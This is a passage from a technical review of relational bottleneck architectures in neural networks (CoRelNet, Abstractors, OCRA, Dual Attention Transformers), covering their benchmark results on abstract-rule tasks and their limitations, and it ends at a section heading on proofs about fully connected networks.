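I(Z; Y) = I(X; Y)

Z is also minimal if no other sufficient representation has less information about the input, I(X; Z). The two aims pull against each other, so the usual approach is to look for the Z that minimises

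I(X; Z) − β I(Z; Y)

The first term penalizes keeping information about the input, the second rewards keeping information that helps predict the answer, and β sets the size of the reward.

In the same/different task, with 100 characters and equally common answers, a pair of pictures carries about 11 bits of information. The answer accounts for 1 bit, and the rest specifies which characters the pictures show. A network that passes on only whether the pictures match keeps the 1 bit the task requires, instead of the full 11 bits in the two entity vectors.

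For a problem with entities x<sub>1</sub> to x<sub>N</sub>, Webb and colleagues define a relational signal as

R = {r(x<sub>i</sub>, x<sub>j</sub>)} for all i ≠ j

where r is a function that takes two entities and returns a relation between them. A task is relational if some signal of this form is sufficient for the answer. A network limited to such signals has fewer representations to search through, and at least one of them is certain to work. Finding a minimal representation from data is very hard for inputs such as images, so Webb and colleagues leave it to the architecture to discard the rest.

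The definition doesn't specify what makes r a relation. A function that returned both entities unchanged would fit the formula, and R would then keep everything. In practice, the networks in the review compute relations as inner products, which reduce each pair of vectors to a single number.

### From one row to the whole matrix

A relation matrix has a row and a column for every item in the problem, and the cell in row *i* and column *j* contains the inner product of entity vectors *i* and *j*. The scores that the ESBN computes for item *t* are row *t* of this matrix, up to the diagonal. By the last item, the ESBN has computed every cell below the diagonal, and the cells above it contain the same numbers because the matrix is symmetric. The controller receives a mixture of role vectors for each row instead of the matrix itself, and has to retain what it needs from earlier rows.

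In *On Neural Architecture Inductive Biases for Relational Tasks*, Kerg and colleagues asked whether the matrix would be enough by itself. Their Compositional Relational Network (CoRelNet) has no memory and no controller, and solves a problem in four steps:

1. The encoder turns each picture into an entity vector, and temporal context normalisation rescales the vectors.
2. The network takes the inner product of every entity vector with every other one and with itself.
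3. Softmax turns each row of the resulting matrix into positive weights that add up to 1.
4. A decoder, a fully connected network with one hidden layer, receives all the cells as one long list and produces the answer.

Steps 2 and 3 together give

R<sub>ij</sub> = exp(z<sub>i</sub> · z<sub>j</sub>) / Σ<sub>k</sub> exp(z<sub>i</sub> · z<sub>k</sub>)

Suppose, as in the ESBN example, that identical characters have an inner product of 4 and different ones an inner product of 0. The matrix for ABA is then

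| | star | moon | star |
|---|---|---|---|
| **star** | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| **moon** | 0.02 | 0.96 | 0.02 |
| **star** | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.50 |

and the matrix for ABB is

| | star | moon | moon |
|---|---|---|---|
| **star** | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| **moon** | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| **moon** | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The decoder receives nine numbers in each case and only has to learn which answer goes with each set of numbers. Any other characters with the same inner products would produce the same numbers.

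Every row also includes the item's match with itself, which provides a baseline for the other cells. Three identical characters give 0.33 in every cell, while three different ones give 0.96 on the diagonal and 0.02 elsewhere. The ESBN retrieves the same mixture of role vectors in both cases and needs confidence values to distinguish them.

### Which parts of the two-stream network were unnecessary

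CoRelNet did at least as well as the ESBN on the four picture tasks, even with the fewest training characters. These tasks therefore did not require the ESBN's external memory, recurrent controller or learned role vectors, though withholding the entity vectors still mattered.

CoRelNet's lead was larger on the Relational Games. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on new shapes (hexominoes). Chance is 25 per cent for the colour-and-shape task, which has four possible answers, and 50 per cent for the other tasks.

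| Relation | CoRelNet | ESBN | PrediNet | Relation Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two objects are the same | 94.7 | 60.9 | 99.1 | 92.9 |
| The outer two of three objects in a line are the same | 96.6 | 79.5 | 94.4 | 73.6 |
| The top object also occurs in the bottom row | 96.2 | 74.3 | 92.9 | 71.2 |
| The top object occurs in the bottom row, and the other two there differ | 92.2 | 63.0 | 67.2 | 65.7 |
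| Top and bottom rows follow the same pattern | 97.7 | 81.1 | 50.3 | 50.5 |
| The darker object is to the left of the other | 99.2 | 49.9 | 94.9 | 51.0 |
| Whether colour matches and whether shape matches | 47.2 | 31.2 | 74.9 | 77.5 |

CoRelNet's score on "left of" is surprising, because CoRelNet uses the same symmetric inner product as the ESBN, which scored at chance. Symmetry therefore can't be the only reason the ESBN failed. One likely explanation is the diagonal of CoRelNet's matrix, which contains the inner product of each vector with itself. This is the vector's squared length, which may well depend on the object's brightness, so the decoder could find the darker object by comparing two diagonal cells. If so, the matrix passes on a feature of individual entities, which the formal definition would exclude because it covers only pairs with i ≠ j.

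The last row of the table shows a limitation. Each pair of objects has only one similarity score, which cannot represent similarity in colour and shape separately. An ordinary transformer scored 89.1 per cent on this task.

Kerg and colleagues also tested relations that were missing from training. In one version of identity rules, each four-character row contained at most two different characters in training, as in ABAA, and exactly three in testing, as in ABCA. CoRelNet was nearly perfect after training on six characters. Its accuracy dropped when training left out both ABAA and ABAB, but not when it left out only one of them. Kerg and colleagues suggest that some patterns are basic elements from which the others can be built. ABAA and ABAB are the only training patterns in which the first item matches the third but not the second. Without them, the first and third items match in training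 only when the second matches too. Since the decoder has separate weights for every cell, this is close to Marcus's problem with the fourth digit, but with relations instead of digits.

These separate weights can also be an advantage. When shapes and irrelevant colours came in alternate pictures, CoRelNet stayed close to perfect with very few training shapes, while the ESBN and the transformer got worse. CoRelNet's decoder could learn to ignore the cells that involved colours. But a decoder of this kind works only for problems of one fixed length.

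### The Abstractor

Altabaa, Webb and colleagues (2023), in *Abstractors*, built the bottleneck into a transformer. They changed one element of attention and called the result relational cross-attention:

| | Output for item *i* |
|---|---|
| Self-attention | Σ<sub>j</sub> α<sub>ij</sub> W<sub>v</sub>x<sub>j</sub> |
| Relational cross-attention | Σ<sub>j</sub> α<sub>ij</sub> s<sub>j</sub> |

The weights are the same in both cases. They come from queries and keys as usual, and W<sub>q</sub> and W<sub>k</sub> are the learned matrices that produce these from the entity vectors:

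α<sub>ij</sub> = softmax<sub>j</sub>(W<sub>q</sub>x<sub>i</sub> · W<sub>k</sub>x<sub>j</sub>)

In self-attention, the values are also transformed entity vectors, W<sub>v</sub>x<sub>j</sub>. In relational cross-attention, each value is a vector s<sub>j</sub> learned in training that doesn't depend on the entity. Altabaa and colleagues call these vectors symbols. The simplest version has one symbol for each position in the sequence.

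For the first item of "star, moon, star", the matrix for ABA gives the weights 0.50, 0.01 and 0.50. With these weights, self-attention returns a vector made almost entirely of the star's features, so later layers may come to depend on them. Relational cross-attention returns half of s<sub>1</sub> plus half of s<sub>3</sub>, which roughly means "this item matches the items in positions 1 and 3". It returns the same vector for "key, leaf, key" if the weights are the same.

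If the three symbols were (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the output would be the first row of the relation matrix, (0.50, 0.01, 0.50). Altabaa and colleagues use symbols of this kind, without the softmax, to prove that a single layer can approximate any continuous function of an item's relations to the others.

The symbols serve much the same purpose as the ESBN's role vectors. But the ESBN's controller writes new role vectors for each problem, whereas the Abstractor's positional symbols stay fixed after training. The Abstractor also compares all the items at once. It can run several copies of the calculation in parallel, called attention heads, each with its own query and key matrices. One head can then compare colours while another compares shapes, which CoRelNet cannot do with its single score. A small fully connected network processes each layer's outputs before the next layer mixes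 them again.

### Sorting and mathematics

To test how much data the Abstractor needs, Altabaa and colleagues trained it to sort. They made 48 objects by combining 4 versions of one attribute with 12 of another. Each version was a list of random numbers. The objects were ordered by the first attribute, with ties broken by the second. In each problem, the network received ten objects in random order and had to give their positions in sorted order.

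Training sets ranged from 100 to 3,000 sequences, with ten runs for each size. The Abstractor, with about 387,000 parameters, sorted perfectly after training on 1,000 to 1,500 sequences. A transformer with about 470,000 parameters needed many more, but learned the task with 3,000. A third network replaced relational cross-attention with the standard kind, which retrieves the objects' own vectors, and it also learned much more slowly than the Abstractor. This comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of retrieving those vectors, because the third network also took its queries from the symbols and so did not compare the objects with one another at that step.

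Altabaa and colleagues also tried training both networks on a similar task first, using 3,000 sequences in which the first attribute had a different order. The Abstractor then learned the original order much faster than before, but the transformer did not.

The sorting test used new arrangements of the same 48 objects that appeared in training. It could hardly have tested new objects, because each object is represented by a list of random numbers that doesn't indicate its place in the order. The experiment therefore measures how fast the network learns an order, and provides little evidence about whether it can apply a rule to new entities.

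The mathematics experiment used 2 million training examples for each of five tasks, including expanding polynomials and solving linear equations such as 5z + 2 = 9. The networks read and wrote one character at a time, and Altabaa and colleagues measured how often they correctly predicted the next character of the answer when given the correct characters before it. The network with an Abstractor was more accurate than a transformer of about the same total size on all five tasks, over five runs each. The paper shows the margins only as learning curves.

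This network did not have a strict bottleneck, because its decoder could attend to an ordinary encoder as well as to the Abstractor. It needed the encoder, since solving an equation requires knowing which numbers are in it. In the best version, each character's features also influenced which symbols it received from a learned library of 256, so the symbols could carry some information about the characters. The gain on mathematics is evidence for adding a relational route to a transformer, but not for removing the ordinary one.

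A recent study of language models supports the same limited conclusion. In *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, Brasoveanu, Takmaz and Dotlačil (2026) trained small models on 10 million words of text, with relational attention in some of their 12 heads. On BLiMP, which tests whether a model prefers the grammatical sentence in a pair, the best of these models scored 70.7 per cent, compared with 68.2 for the best standard transformer. The gains were largest on structural matters such as subject-verb agreement. Accuracy was highest when half the heads were relational and fell when more were. The two kinds of model also differed in details such as the method for setting their starting weights, so relational attention may not account for all of this modest gain.

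### Relations with a direction

Separate query and key matrices allow a network to express relations such as "greater than", which the symmetric inner product cannot. Suppose the entity vector for an object of size *x* is (*x*, 1), the query matrix leaves it unchanged, and the key matrix turns it into (1, −*x*). For objects of sizes 5 and 3, the two comparisons are

(5, 1) · (1, −3) = 5 − 3 = 2

(3, 1) · (1, −5) = 3 − 5 = −2

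The sign shows which object is larger. With the original vectors, the inner product would be 16 in both directions. In an experiment on pairs of random objects, Altabaa and colleagues found that networks could learn an order with asymmetric inner products but not with symmetric ones.

The extra freedom has a cost, since networks with separate matrices generalised worse on sameness in the tests by Kerg and colleagues.

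Separate matrices can also let the features of a single entity through the bottleneck. If the key matrix in the example turned every object into (1, 0), the score would be *x*, the size of the first object, with no comparison. Webb and colleagues note that inner products of two different encoders can approximate any function of a pair. They present this as a strength, but it includes functions that ignore one of the entities. Their review's claim that inner products guarantee purely relational processing is therefore too strong for asymmetric inner products. A network limited to a few such numbers per pair is still biased toward relations, because it has little room for the features of individual entities.

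### Relations between relations

Judging whether two rows follow the same pattern requires comparing relations with one another. For this, Webb and colleagues suggest feeding the output of one bottleneck into another. Awni Altabaa and John Lafferty developed a way to do this in *Learning Hierarchical Relational Representations through Relational Convolutions*. Their network detects small patterns in a relation matrix, much as a convolutional network detects edges in an image.

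It begins with several relations per pair, so that each cell R[i, j] contains a list of numbers instead of one. It then takes a group *g* of items, usually three, and compares their part of the matrix with a learned template *f*:

⟨R[g], f⟩ = Σ<sub>i,j in g</sub> Σ<sub>k</sub> R[i, j, k] f[i, j, k]

Suppose there is one relation, which is 1 for a match and 0 for a mismatch. A template for ABA has 1 wherever ABA has a match and −1 elsewhere. A group that follows ABA scores 5, and one that follows ABB scores 1. With several templates, each group gets a list of scores that describes its pattern. The next layer compares these lists as if they were entities. "Star, moon, star" and "key, leaf, key" get the same list, so they match at the second level although they share no pictures.

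Altabaa and Lafferty tested this network on the card game Set. Each card has a colour, a number, a shape and a fill, with three possibilities for each. Three cards form a "set" if, for every attribute, they are all the same or all different. Only 1,080 of the 85,320 possible trios qualify. The network was given five cards and had to classify them by whether they contained a set. Altabaa and Lafferty trained it on 70 per cent of the sets and tested it on others.

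The relational convolutional network was right in 97.9 per cent of cases. The best competitor, a graph attention network, reached 67.5 per cent, while CoRelNet and the transformer both scored 56.3 per cent and PrediNet 51.3 per cent. Altabaa and Lafferty tuned the competitors in 1,600 training runs but left their own network at its default training settings.

The result depends on having several relations per pair. With only one relation, nine of ten runs stayed below 65 per cent. With separate query and key matrices, the network learned its training examples but did not generalise.

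The gap is large partly because the design fits the game so closely. The network examined every group of three cards and ignored their order, which matches the definition of a set, and its encoder had already learned to recognise all four attributes. The test also used new trios of familiar cards. Altabaa and Lafferty note that their tasks need no more than two levels of relations.

### Comparing pairs without a bottleneck

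The Relation Network and PrediNet also work with pairs of entities, but they can pass on more than the relations between them. The Relation Network applies a small network to each pair, and this small network has to learn how to compare the two entities. If some feature of a single entity predicts the answer in training, the small network can pass that feature on.

PrediNet subtracts one transformed entity vector from another:

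D = E<sub>1</sub>W − E<sub>2</sub>W

Here E<sub>1</sub> and E<sub>2</sub> are two entity vectors selected by attention, and W is a learned matrix. Identical entities always give zeros, so sameness looks the same for all of them, but the result for two different entities depends on the pair. If red is (1, 0), blue is (0, 1) and green is (2, 1), then red minus blue is (1, −1) and green minus blue is (2, 0), and the next layer may learn to rely on the particular differences in the training data. Inner products also vary between pairs, but only along one dimension, because each is a single number.

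The results on the Relational Games partly support this account. PrediNet was slightly better than CoRelNet at judging sameness in new shapes, but PrediNet, the Relation Network and the transformer all performed at chance when comparing the patterns of two rows.

In Altabaa and Lafferty's test on striped patterns without temporal context normalisation, however, CoRelNet did badly, while some networks without a bottleneck did well. PrediNet judged sameness with 98.3 per cent accuracy, the transformer with 99.3 and an ordinary convolutional network that saw the whole image with 97.6. The convolutional network also scored 95.3 per cent in judging whether the top object occurs in the bottom row, a task on which CoRelNet was close to chance.

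A bottleneck alone therefore doesn't protect a network from unfamiliar entities, because their vectors may produce inner products that were absent from the decoder's training. The relational convolutional network did better, at 97.4 and 88.0 per cent, perhaps because it has 16 relations for each pair and can use some when others fail.

### Separate codes for separate features

A bottleneck may also affect what the encoder learns, because the encoder's only training signal comes through the comparisons. Campbell and Cohen (2024), in *A Relational Inductive Bias for Dimensional Abstraction in Neural Networks*, trained two networks with the same kind of encoder to judge how similar two shapes were. The shapes varied independently in size and brightness. One network based its answer on the distance between the two entity vectors, while the other passed both vectors to a fully connected network.

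The network with the bottleneck learned faster and was quicker to generalise to sizes and brightnesses outside the training range. Its entity vectors formed a flat grid, with size varying in one direction and brightness in a perpendicular direction. In such an orthogonal code, a change in brightness does not affect the code for size. The other network's vectors lay on a curved surface that mixed the two features.

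This finding follows in part from the training targets, which were based on distances in a space whose two axes were size and brightness. A network that answers with the distance between its vectors can match those targets only by arranging the vectors in the same way, apart from a rotation or reflection. The bottleneck made the encoder reproduce a structure that was already in the targets. Campbell and Cohen acknowledge that their method is partly supervised and compare the targets to what children learn when adults tell them which things are alike.

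Their second experiment used quadrilaterals, from squares to irregular shapes. Each problem showed five versions of one shape in different sizes and rotations, and a sixth with one corner moved. People find the odd one out more easily when the other five are regular, but baboons do not. The network with the bottleneck had a pattern of errors similar to people's. The errors of a network trained with SimCLR, a standard method that also learns by comparing images, were more like the baboons'.

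Campbell and Cohen then used linear regression to predict how regular a shape was from each network's entity vectors. The bottleneck network's vectors accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in regularity, compared with 68 per cent for SimCLR's, but SimCLR's were better for identifying the type of shape (92 against 86 per cent). SimCLR also compares entity vectors, so the difference is probably due at least as much to how the two networks were trained as to the bottleneck.

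## Tasks that need more than relations

A network that passes on only relations can't answer a question about what an entity is like. Suppose it receives three objects, two of them identical, and must answer "yes" if the odd one out is red. One problem is "green leaf, green leaf, red star" and another is "green leaf, green leaf, blue star". If identical objects have an inner product of 4 and different ones an inner product of 0, both problems have the same relation matrix:

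| | leaf | leaf | star |
|---|---|---|---|
| **leaf** | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| **leaf** | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| **star** | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The matrix shows that the third object is the odd one out but not what colour it is. A network that answers only from the matrix must give both problems the same answer, so it will get one of them wrong no matter how much training data it has.

One remedy is to add a red patch to every problem, so that the network can compare the odd one out with the patch. This turns the feature "red" into the relation "same colour as the patch". But the designer has to know in advance that red matters, and the network needs a comparison that responds to colour and ignores shape.

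### Several relations at once

A single inner product can't easily separate colour from shape. Suppose the first two numbers of an entity vector encode colour, with red as (1, 0) and blue as (0, 1), and the last two encode shape, with star as (1, 0) and moon as (0, 1). A red star is then (1, 0, 1, 0). The table compares the red star with four objects, first by one inner product over the whole vector and then by two attention heads that each use half of it.

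| Compared with a red star | One inner product | Colour head | Shape head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red star | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Blue star | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Red moon | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Blue moon | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A score of 1 could mean "same shape, different colour" or "same colour, different shape", while the two heads give a different pair of numbers in each case. An encoder could avoid this ambiguity by doubling the numbers for shape, so that the four combinations would score 5, 4, 1 and 0. But images rarely produce such clean scores, and every further attribute would need its own range. CoRelNet's poor performance on the colour-and-shape task suggests that it did not learn such a solution.

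A model with several heads can learn to compare different attributes with different heads. *Learning Hierarchical Relational Representations through Relational Convolutions* reports that, in the experiment on the card game Set, the learned relations corresponded to the cards' four attributes, which the encoder could already recognise.

### Answers that draw an entity

In the picture tasks, the network answers with a position such as "option 3". If it has to draw the missing character instead, it needs the entity vector that the bottleneck withholds. The generative version of the ESBN, by Sinha and colleagues, retrieves this vector from memory with a query q from the controller and passes it straight to a decoder:

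ẑ = g Σ<sub>i</sub> softmax(r · q)<sub>i</sub> z<sub>i</sub>

Here r<sub>i</sub> and z<sub>i</sub> are the stored role and entity vectors, and g is a gate value.

If the top row is "star, moon, key" and the bottom row begins "key, star", the controller has to produce a query that matches the role vector stored with the moon. It can do this without any information about what a moon looks like.

When the network draws its answer, the problems don't have to include wrong options, so the training set can be even smaller than in the multiple-choice version. With 97 of the 100 characters held out, the training set contains three characters and 36 problems, which the network went through 2,500 times. Sinha and colleagues counted a drawing as correct if it was closer to the right character than to any of the other 99. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

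| Network and answer | *m* = 0 | *m* = 50 | *m* = 85 | *m* = 95 | *m* = 97 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Encoder and decoder pretrained on all 100 characters* | | | | | |
| ESBN, drawing | 99 | 99 | 99 | 99 | 99 |
| Neural Turing Machine, drawing | 100 | 22 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| LSTM, drawing | 100 | 14 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| *No part trained on the held-out characters* | | | | | |
| ESBN, drawing | 100 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
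| ESBN, choosing from four options | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99 | – |

After training on 36 problems, the ESBN could retrieve the right character, but only if its decoder had already learned to draw that character. Without this pretraining, it failed to draw the answer, while a version that chose from options remained almost perfect. Sinha and colleagues attribute the failure to the decoder. This is plausible, but they did not check whether the ESBN had retrieved the right vector. A network could avoid the problem by returning the stored picture itself, if the answer is among the pictures it has received.

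*Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) proposes a general rule that fits this result: an output inherits the limits of every fitted component on the path to it. The decoder is on the path to a drawing but not to an answer such as "option 3". The encoder is on both paths and had not seen the held-out characters either, but it caused no trouble because it only had to give different characters different vectors, whereas the decoder had to reproduce each character. The rule is therefore useful only if one also considers what the task requires of each component.

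### Scenes with several objects

The ESBN and CoRelNet receive each object as a separate picture, in an order chosen in advance, so they don't need to separate the objects themselves. Webb, Mondal and Cohen (2023), in *Systematic Visual Reasoning through Object-Centric Relational Abstraction*, presented OCRA, a network that instead receives the whole problem as one image and works in four steps.

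1. **Finding the objects.** OCRA uses slot attention, a method that divides an image among a fixed number of vectors called slots. The slots start with random values and compete for each location in the image. After three rounds, each slot should cover one object.
2. **Separating features from position.** For each slot *k*, the network computes one vector z<sub>k</sub> for what the object looks like and another, m<sub>k</sub>, for where it is.
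3. **Comparing pairs.** The network takes the inner product of two transformed feature vectors and adds both positions:

   r<sub>kl</sub> = (W<sub>z</sub>z<sub>k</sub> · W<sub>z</sub>z<sub>l</sub>) w<sub>r</sub> + W<sub>m</sub>m<sub>k</sub> + W<sub>m</sub>m<sub>l</sub>

Here W<sub>z</sub> and W<sub>m</sub> are learned matrices, and w<sub>r</sub> is a learned vector that turns the single score into a list of numbers.
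4. **Comparing relations.** A transformer takes the vectors for all pairs and produces the answer. In multiple-choice tasks, it scores a separate image for each option, showing the problem with that option inserted.

The position vectors are necessary because slots come in random order. ABA and ABB both contain one matching pair and one odd item, so their relation matrices differ only in the order of the rows and columns. If that order is random, a network can't distinguish the two patterns from the matrices alone. The position vectors mark which places match or, in the terms used for the ESBN, bind each relation to the places it connects.

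Webb and colleagues tested OCRA on the four picture tasks, placing the characters in one image and shifting each at random by up to five pixels. They compared it with models that fed the same slots into an ordinary transformer, an ESBN or CoRelNet, and with GAMR, a network that uses attention to inspect one part of an image after another. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on held-out characters.

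| Network | Held out (*m*) | Same/different | Relational match-to-sample | Distribution-of-three | Identity rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OCRA | 95 | 88.0 | 85.3 | 86.4 | 92.8 |
| Slots and transformer | 95 | 68.5 | 74.0 | 60.6 | 78.3 |
| GAMR | 95 | 83.5 | 72.2 | 68.6 | 66.2 |
| Slots and ESBN | 95 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 25.6 | 50.3 |
| Slots and CoRelNet | 95 | 50.5 | 49.8 | 26.8 | 43.5 |
| OCRA | 50 | 96.0 | 99.3 | 97.9 | 98.0 |
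| Slots and transformer | 50 | 96.0 | 99.1 | 99.1 | 99.1 |

With five training characters, OCRA was clearly the best. The ESBN and CoRelNet, which had been nearly perfect with separate pictures, did badly once the order of the objects was random. With 15 training characters (*m* = 85), OCRA clearly led only on same/different, and with 50, the slots followed by an ordinary transformer did as well as OCRA. Webb and colleagues write that OCRA outperformed all the other networks in every condition, but their own tables contradict this.

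OCRA also had more prior training than the ESBN. The researchers had pretrained its slots on 180,000 images of other characters, from which they removed any that closely resembled the test characters. OCRA could learn the rules from five characters only because this pretraining had taught it to find objects. Without it, accuracy at *m* = 95 fell to 58.7 per cent on match-to-sample and 53.5 per cent on identity rules.

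A second benchmark, CLEVR-ART, uses realistic images of three-dimensional shapes. The networks were trained on small and medium rubber cubes in four colours and tested on large metal spheres and cylinders in four other colours. OCRA scored 93.3 per cent on match-to-sample, against 87.5 for the slots and transformer, but 77.1 on identity rules, against 78.8. Neither score on identity rules is impressive, because a network that ignored the top row could reach 67 per cent if the three patterns were equally common, as in the original task.

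Webb and colleagues also replaced the inner product with other ways of combining two slots. At *m* = 95, a small network that received both feature vectors reduced accuracy to 63.6 per cent on match-to-sample and 76.6 per cent on identity rules. A learned linear layer that reduced each pair to one number lowered accuracy to 50.7 and 48.1 per cent. They tested the linear layer to find out whether the inner product helps only because it compresses each pair. The result shows that compression is not enough, but the linear layer is a weak comparison. It can only add a number computed from one object to a number computed from the other, so it can't detect a match by itself.

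OCRA computes one score per pair of objects, so, like CoRelNet, it has difficulty with several relations at once. Webb and colleagues suggest adding several heads for this. OCRA also scales poorly because its transformer compares every pair with every other pair, and the number of pairs grows from 15 for six objects to 435 for 30. Slot-based Abstractors address both problems by applying relational cross-attention to the slots. The Abstractor has several heads and returns one vector per object instead of one per pair.

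### Distractors, noise and harder matrices

The simpler relational networks handle irrelevant variation poorly. Webb and colleagues report that Mohit Vaishnav and Thomas Serre, who designed GAMR, added random shifts or visual noise to tasks like the four picture tasks. Both changes significantly reduced the accuracy of the ESBN, the transformer and the Relation Network, so the problem is not specific to relational designs. OCRA's results show that a network with a bottleneck can tolerate small shifts if it first locates the objects, but they don't include tests with noise.

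Irrelevant features are a different problem, because a network that has found an object must still select which of its features to compare. OCRA's matrix W<sub>z</sub> can learn to suppress a feature such as colour. On CLEVR-ART, the matrix would have to learn this from cubes in four colours and apply it to spheres in four other colours.

The Synthetic Visual Reasoning Test (SVRT) covers a wider range of rules. It has 23 tasks, each requiring a network to sort images into two categories. With 1,000 training examples per task, OCRA scored 90.3 per cent on tasks about sameness, compared with 89.9 for the slots and transformer and 82.1 for GAMR. On tasks about spatial arrangement, such as which shapes touch, OCRA scored lowest at 95.0 per cent, compared with 97.9 for the slots and transformer and 98.7 for GAMR. OCRA's bottleneck is built around similarity, so it helps less on tasks that depend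 on other properties.

Distribution-of-three and identity rules are also much simpler than a full set of Raven's matrices, which can combine several rules in one grid. Sinha and colleagues report that, as of 2020, the best networks reached 95 per cent on a balanced version of RAVEN and 98 per cent on the standard part of Procedurally Generated Matrices, typically after training on about a million problems. When the test problems in Procedurally Generated Matrices contained values outside the training range, the best score was 25.9 per cent, compared with 12.5 per cent for guessing among the eight options. Neither Sinha and colleagues nor Webb and colleagues tested the ESBN on these benchmarks. Webb and colleagues expected that it would first need a way to attend to one element of a scene at a time.

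### Ordinary and relational attention side by side

Altabaa and Lafferty (2024), in *Disentangling and Integrating Relational and Sensory Information in Transformer Architectures*, developed a more general solution, the Dual Attention Transformer. Some heads in each layer use ordinary attention and retrieve features, while the others use relational attention:

output<sub>i</sub> = Σ<sub>j</sub> α<sub>ij</sub> (W<sub>r</sub>r<sub>ij</sub> + W<sub>s</sub>s<sub>j</sub>)

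The weight α<sub>ij</sub> determines how much item *i* attends to item *j*. The vector r<sub>ij</sub> contains the results of several comparisons between them, each with its own query and key matrices, and s<sub>j</sub> is a symbol that identifies item *j*. In the Abstractor, α<sub>ij</sub> has to serve as both the attention weight and the relation. With a separate r<sub>ij</sub>, a head can attend to the previous word based on one criterion and retrieve how it compares with the current word in 64 other respects.

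Each layer combines the outputs of all its heads, so the network can learn the rule about the red odd one out. Relational heads can find the object that matches no other, ordinary heads can supply its colour, and later layers can combine this information.

On the Relational Games, the mixed network needed fewer training examples than standard transformers, especially for comparing the patterns of two rows. A version with only relational heads did slightly better still, so including ordinary heads did little harm on tasks that did not need them. The tests used new problems, with shapes from the same families as in training.

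The mixed network also did better than a standard transformer on tasks that are not purely relational. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, it classified 89.7 per cent correctly, compared with 86.4 per cent for a standard transformer with more parameters. On linear equations, the largest mixed network predicted 73.1 per cent of the answer's characters correctly, compared with 53.2 per cent for the largest standard transformer. The standard transformer got worse as it grew, so training difficulties may explain part of that gap.

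### Larger models and more data

Altabaa and Lafferty trained language models of three sizes on 10 billion tokens of educational web text. They measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model chooses between, so lower is better.

| Approximate size (parameters) | Standard transformer | Dual Attention Transformer | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 16.94 | 16.09 | 5.0% |
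| 750 million | 14.65 | 14.31 | 2.3% |
| 1.3 billion | 13.63 | 13.43 | 1.5% |

The mixed model was better at every size, with slightly fewer parameters, but its advantage shrank by more than two thirds as the models grew. This happened even though the largest model made twice as many comparisons per pair as the smaller ones. Altabaa and Lafferty say their implementation runs more slowly than a standard transformer because it lacks the usual hardware optimisations. A gain of 1.5 per cent might therefore disappear if both models had the same computing time. All three sizes used the same amount of text, so the table does not show what would happen with more data.

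In 2026, Brasoveanu and colleagues reported a gain of about 2.5 points on grammar with models trained on 10 million words. With 100 million words, their 12-layer mixed model scored 79.8 per cent on the same grammar test, compared with 74.7 for the official baseline of the competition they entered. But the baseline was smaller and used a different training method, so the difference can't be attributed to relational attention. They leave open whether the advantage grows or shrinks with more data.

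They found that the best type of relational attention depends on the amount of data. At 10 million words, the Abstractor's simpler version did as well as the full version with separate comparisons. At 100 million words, the full version did better on six of seven benchmarks in one matched pair of models, but its training failed in another experiment. The result at 10 million words conflicts with an earlier test by Altabaa and Lafferty, in which a language model with the simpler heads did no better than a standard transformer.

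None of these language experiments tested models on held-out entities. They measure how well a model predicts or judges text, which could improve without the model getting better at applying a rule to an unseen word. The closest evidence on how scale affects performance on held-out entities comes from OCRA, which had a large lead over the model combining slots with a transformer with five training characters but none with 50.

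### Softening the separation

Webb and colleagues suggested that a penalty during training could encourage the ESBN's two streams to stay separate without forcing them to. They gave no formula, but one possible form is

loss = error + λ × (information about entity features in the controller)

With a large λ, the network would behave almost as if the streams were separate, and with λ = 0 nothing would keep them apart. At intermediate values, a feature would pass between the streams only if it reduced the error enough to outweigh the penalty. The colour of the odd one out would pass, but the shape of a character in an ABA problem should not.

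Such a penalty would be weaker than a bottleneck in one respect, because it acts only on the entities used in training. A controller that has learned to ignore their features might still react to the features of a new entity, whereas a bottleneck withholds the vectors of all entities, including new ones.

The Dual Attention Transformer softens the restriction to relations in a different way. It has no penalty, and training determines how much the network uses each route. Even its relational heads are not always strictly relational, because in the language models, as in the Abstractor's best version for mathematics, a token's features influence which symbol it receives.

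Letting a model use entities' features as well as their relations reduces accuracy most when there are few training entities. In OCRA, passing the slots directly to the transformer reduced accuracy by about 11 points on both match-to-sample and identity rules with five training characters, but made almost no difference with 50. If the rule depends only on relations, a designer who expects only a handful of training entities has good reason to keep features strictly separate from relations.

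## What can be proved about standard networks and unseen symbols

Experiments can establish that a standard network fails with five training characters, but not that it would still fail with five million. *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?* (Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues, 2024) proves that fully connected networks with a separate input unit for each symbol at each position do not learn a large family of tasks, however much data they get. It also proves that very wide transformers learn all of these tasks if the data are plentiful and varied enough. Both proofs rest on assumptions that limit what they imply about the networks people use.

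### Template tasks

A template is a string of ordinary symbols and placeholders, called wildcards. Replacing each wildcard with a symbol turns the template into an example. Different wildcards must get different symbols, and no wildcard may get a symbol that the template already contains. If α and β are wildcards, the template ααβST matches QQRST. It does not match QQQST, because α and β would both be Q, or QQSST, because β would be S, which is already in the template.

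A template task gives each template a label. The simplest task labels αα with +1 and αβ with −1. The training data might label AA and BB with +1, and AB and BA with −1. A model that has learned the rule should output +1 for CC and −1 for CD, even though C and D never appeared in training.

Templates can also describe short programs. The program "α = 1; β = −1; print(α)" has the label +1, and the same program ending in "print(β)" has the label −1, whatever the variables are called. The four picture tasks also fit the definition if a token replaces each picture, though this leaves out the work of recognising the pictures. Distribution-of-three has 144 templates in this version, because the top row is always αβγ, the bottom row can be in 6 orders and the four options can be in 24.

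A trained model *f* generalises on unseen symbols, with error ε and failure probability δ, if for every string *x* that matches a template *z* of the task

(*f*(*x*) − label(*z*))² ≤ ε

with probability at least 1 − δ. The probability covers the chance elements in the model, such as its training sample. Because the condition applies to each matching string, a good average over strings is not enough.

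### The proof that fully connected networks fail

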